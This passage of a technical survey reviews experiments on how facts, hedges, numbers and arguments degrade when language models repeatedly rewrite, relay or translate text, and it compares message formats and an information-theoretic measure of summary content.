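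These rates come from one article, and some categories contain a single detail. Riverside may have survived because it was central to the story, not because place names last especially well. The first sentence of the article also gave the duration, two years, which soon disappeared, so appearing in that sentence doesn't fully explain why Riverside survived.

The missing details were also hard to recover or even notice. When a final call rewrote the last message for a human reader, the average count rose only from 8.7 to 8.8. People who read material that had gone through 100 steps found it more polished and credible than the originals, but they remembered fewer facts.

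### Hedges and competing arguments

The article's hedges, such as "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that tentative claims therefore end up stated as firm ones. Their counts do not show how often this happened, because the claims disappeared just as quickly, and a claim lost along with its hedge is not passed on as a firm one.

In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara tested certainty directly, using ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight. The versions had the same content, but their wording ranged from very tentative to absolute. Their certainty scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and after 100 steps all were close to 4.4. The tentative versions had gained up to 1.78 points and the assertive ones had lost up to 2.60.

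Repeated passing removes most of the difference in wording between a guess and an established result, though it does not make every claim sound more certain. If two readers report conflicting facts, a manager can no longer use their wording to judge which had better support.

Disagreements also became less visible. A text about personal data presented three views and noted that each had drawbacks. After 100 steps, the messages contained an average of 0.91 of these views, and 59% still mentioned a trade-off. The count of views relied on keywords, so it may have missed some that the model had reworded.

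Another test better reflects how information competes to be kept in chunk reading. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed on eight arguments about housing and campus speech, each both alone and in a text with three others. When the arguments appeared together, the stronger ones kept 25% of their key ideas and the weaker ones 14%. These shares were 3 percentage points lower for the stronger arguments and 15 points lower for the weaker ones than when each was passed on alone. With only eight arguments, this difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.13$). In one of the clearer cases, an environmental argument for allowing apartment buildings kept 34% of its ideas when passed on alone and 14% alongside the others.

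The model could compare all four arguments because it had them from the start, whereas a model reading chunks has to choose what to keep before it has seen the later text that will need the same space.

### When a number survives but its meaning changes

A translation should not omit anything, so a chain of translations mainly tests for distortion. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 texts from each of three collections, and a stronger model checked the claims in each result against the original.

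Llama lost little accuracy when it translated news articles through French, but accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai. In the most complex chain, each round translated the text through four other languages and back, with random choices between the two models. After ten such rounds, or 50 translations, only about 5% of the claims were still correct.

In one text translated through Thai, a truck driver was fined because slabs fell off the truck and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000 after a rock fell from it. By the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it. By the hundredth, the compensation had gone to a small car.

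The number 50,000 survived all 100 rounds, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. The cause changed too, since the vehicle that had dropped its load became the victim. A test that only searches the state for the correct number would count this as a success. Models that read chunks do not normally translate between languages, so the rates of loss may not apply to them. But they can also attach a correct number to the wrong person or event. MemAgent made a similar mistake about Tata's headquarters.

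### Does the message format matter?

A program can require each reader to write in a fixed format, such as a list of facts with labeled fields. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested five formats in six-step relays. Each message began as a work briefing with twelve facts about people, quantities, deadlines and dependencies. Zeng instructed each model to pass on the complete briefing.

With a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the format hardly mattered. After six steps, a grader could still recover at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. With a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, recovery ranged from 61.2% to 81.7% depending on the format. The next table shows how the small model lost facts, using a stricter measure that counts only facts still in their original wording.

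| Format | After step 1 | After step 6 | Points lost between steps 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact and exact names and numbers | 94.7% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 16.6 |
| JSON (a data format) with six fixed fields | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 |
| Subject–relation–object lines | 83.0% | 64.5% | 18.5 |
| Label–value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 13.2 |

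A small model loses facts when it first converts prose into a rigid format, but the fixed fields then help it keep the rest. Facts written as subject–relation–object lines disappeared slightly faster than those in free prose, so structure alone was not enough. Zeng suggests that fixed fields give each fact a stable place in the message. The separate fields in COSMIR's memory could help for the same reason.

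Over six steps, precise prose remained the best format for the small model. Zeng estimates that the fixed fields would overtake it after nine or ten steps if each format kept losing facts at its current rate. A 200-chunk chain would run far past that point, but its readers would also have to fit new facts into the fields, which readers in the relay did not have to do.

Extra work caused little loss in the strong model. When each call also had to identify the most urgent part of the briefing, messages became 24% to 53% longer, but recall changed by no more than 1.8 points in any format. Zeng did not repeat this test with the small model, which had much more room to get worse.

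Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step of the small model's relays. In every format, the wrong name remained three steps later in 83% to 100% of the chains, almost the same rate as for correct names (86% to 100%). The mistake did not noticeably damage the other facts. Later models had nothing in the message from which to tell that the name was wrong, so a fixed format can help preserve a reader's mistake as well as a correct fact.

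Zeng attributes the difference between the two relays to model capability. This is plausible, but comparing these two models can't establish it, because they came from different developers and differed in size and numerical precision. The strong model was also the grader, though a count of the original wording that survived, which needed no grader, gave a similar result.

### How much depends on the instruction

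The library article lost two thirds of its details, while the strong model in Zeng's test lost almost none. The number of steps cannot explain most of this difference, because many kinds of detail in the article had a half-life of three steps or fewer. The instructions probably matter more. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts, which encourages a model to leave things out, while Zeng asked for everything.

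*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises a broader objection to such experiments. It reviews 576 studies that simulate social behavior with language models and finds that 50.6% of the prompts imposed constraints that determined the outcome in advance. When the researchers repeated experiments under stricter rules, some effects disappeared or reversed, including the decay of messages in the telephone game. They also object that a model told to paraphrase a message does not take it in and combine it with its own beliefs, as a person would.

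This objection is strong against using relays as evidence about human rumors. It matters less for chunk reading, where the aim is to learn how models behave and the prompt is part of the system. But the measured rate of loss still depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a different prompt may change it a great deal.

Telling a model to be accurate reduces losses but doesn't always prevent them. In Mohamed and colleagues' tests, a stricter translation prompt preserved more of the facts, but models lost accuracy over 100 rounds of rephrasing even though the prompt told them to preserve the full meaning. Less randomness also helped. When Llama almost always chose the likeliest next word, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds of translation through French and then stayed level. At the most random setting tested, accuracy kept falling.

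A chunk reader also cannot follow an instruction to keep everything for long. Zeng's briefings had only twelve facts, and each message had room for all of them. Once a fixed-size memory is full, the model has to decide what is important, so the instruction in the library experiment may be closer to a chunk reader's task.

### Measuring the information in a summary

In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that, unlike counting planted facts, does not require a list of facts in advance. In their systems, a small model summarizes a text for a given question and a larger model answers from the summary, much like one reader and a manager.

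This method measures how well a summary identifies the text it came from. Suppose a model summarizes 20 patient files. The summary "The patient takes medication" could describe almost any of them, so it contains little information about its source. A summary with an unusual diagnosis and an exact dose probably fits only one file.

He and colleagues measure this by calculating how likely a model would be to write the same summary from each text. Suppose the likelihoods for four texts are in the ratio 80 to 10 to 5 to 5, with the true source first. The average is 25, so the model is 80/25 = 3.2 times as likely to write the summary from the true source as from a text chosen at random. The base-2 logarithm of 3.2 is about 1.7, so the summary contains about 1.7 bits of information about its source. A summary that could only have come from one of the four texts would contain two bits.

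For $N$ texts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with $M$ summaries each, where $z_{ij}$ is summary $j$ of text $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat I(X;Z) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\log_2\frac{p(z_{ij}\mid x_i)}{\bar p(z_{ij})}, \qquad \text{with } \bar p(z) = \frac{p(z\mid x_1) + \dots + p(z\mid x_N)}{N}.$$

This estimates mutual information, the quantity that Chow-Liu ordering uses for pairs of chunks. In the experiments with questions, every probability also depends on the question. Dividing the estimate by the summary's length in tokens gives bits per token.

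He et al. report that summaries by Qwen2.5 7B carried 5.5 times as many bits of information per token as those by Qwen2.5 1.5B. The 7B model's summaries were 4.6 times as concise and led to 1.6 times the accuracy. If these figures come from the same test, its summaries held only about 1.2 times as much information in total (5.5 divided by 4.6), so most of the gain in bits per token came from shorter summaries.

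A larger summarizer also helped more than a larger manager. On questions about patient files, replacing a summarizer of about 1 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%, while increasing the manager from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by 12%. When the summary caused the error, it contained a wrong answer in 36% of cases, no answer in 33%, and too few necessary details in 30%.

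The measure cannot exceed $\log_2 N$, which is 4.3 bits for the 20 texts in these experiments, while a single patient file contains far more information than that. In principle, a summary with only the patient's name could reach the maximum and still be useless for answering a question about a dose. On a set of financial reports, the estimates stopped rising once the summarizer had 3 billion parameters.

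The probabilities are another source of error, because models with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense. He and colleagues therefore mostly calculated the probabilities with a separate model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also found a strong correlation between the information in summaries of web pages and how well a model could predict answers from them ($r = -0.84$ with perplexity, where lower is better). The measure is therefore useful for comparing summarizers, but it can't show which details are missing.

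He and colleagues mainly studied a single exchange between summarizer and manager. In a relay, true mutual information can never increase, because each model receives nothing but the previous message. If $Z_t$ is the message after step $t$, then

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t).$$

However, the estimate could stay near its ceiling while many details disappear. After 100 steps, the library article's last message would probably still be easy to pick out from 19 unrelated articles, because it named Riverside and often gave the cost. Measures of similarity in meaning can also miss lost details. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that the final messages had a similarity of about 0.78 to the original, although two thirds of the details were gone.

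### Losses by kind of information

The table below groups the results by whether models received new text between rewrites. Most entries come from one or two texts or models, and the percentages measure different things, so the entries cannot be ranked. Where no study measured the state directly, the table gives the closest result.

| Kind of information | Relays and single compressions, with no new text | Chunk reading and long sessions, with new text |
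|---|---|---|
| Names | Ghafouri and Ferrara: the place survived in 100% of chains, the organization in 50%, people in 25–50% | Chang and colleagues: 7.3 unexplained people, objects or places per 100 sentences of running summary |
| Numbers | Ghafouri and Ferrara: the cost and quantities over 50%, dates 35%, percentages under 25%. Zahn and Chana: 0–80% of exact values after one twofold compression | Colaco and Lahjouji: 33–56% of labeled facts with summaries, about 95% with an archive |
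| Counts | Ghafouri and Ferrara: the 6–3 vote survived in 30% of chains, but no model had to update it | Ji and colleagues: in one example, MemAgent counted ten of ten events and ReMemR1 counted one |
| Qualifications | Ghafouri and Ferrara: under 25% of hedges, with half lost after one step | Zahn and Chana: 91%, 62% and 46% of exceptions to common defaults after one, two and three rounds |
| Causal links | Mohamed and colleagues: cause and victim changed places in one example | Chang and colleagues: 2.75 missing reasons or motives per 100 sentences of running summary |
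| Details of unknown relevance | Ghafouri and Ferrara: 34% of all details after 100 steps. Zeng: at least 97% after six steps with a strong model told to keep everything | Li, Wu and colleagues: final-answer F1 of 74.5 with copied passages and at most 49.2 with other memories, when an explanation came 128 chunks later |

Details could survive chunk reading better or worse than the relay results suggest. A relay adds no new text whose details could replace the old ones, so details may last longer in a relay than in chunk reading. But the library relay also gave the models no question. A chunk reader that has been told to report the council's vote may be more likely to keep it, and a later chunk may mention the vote again.
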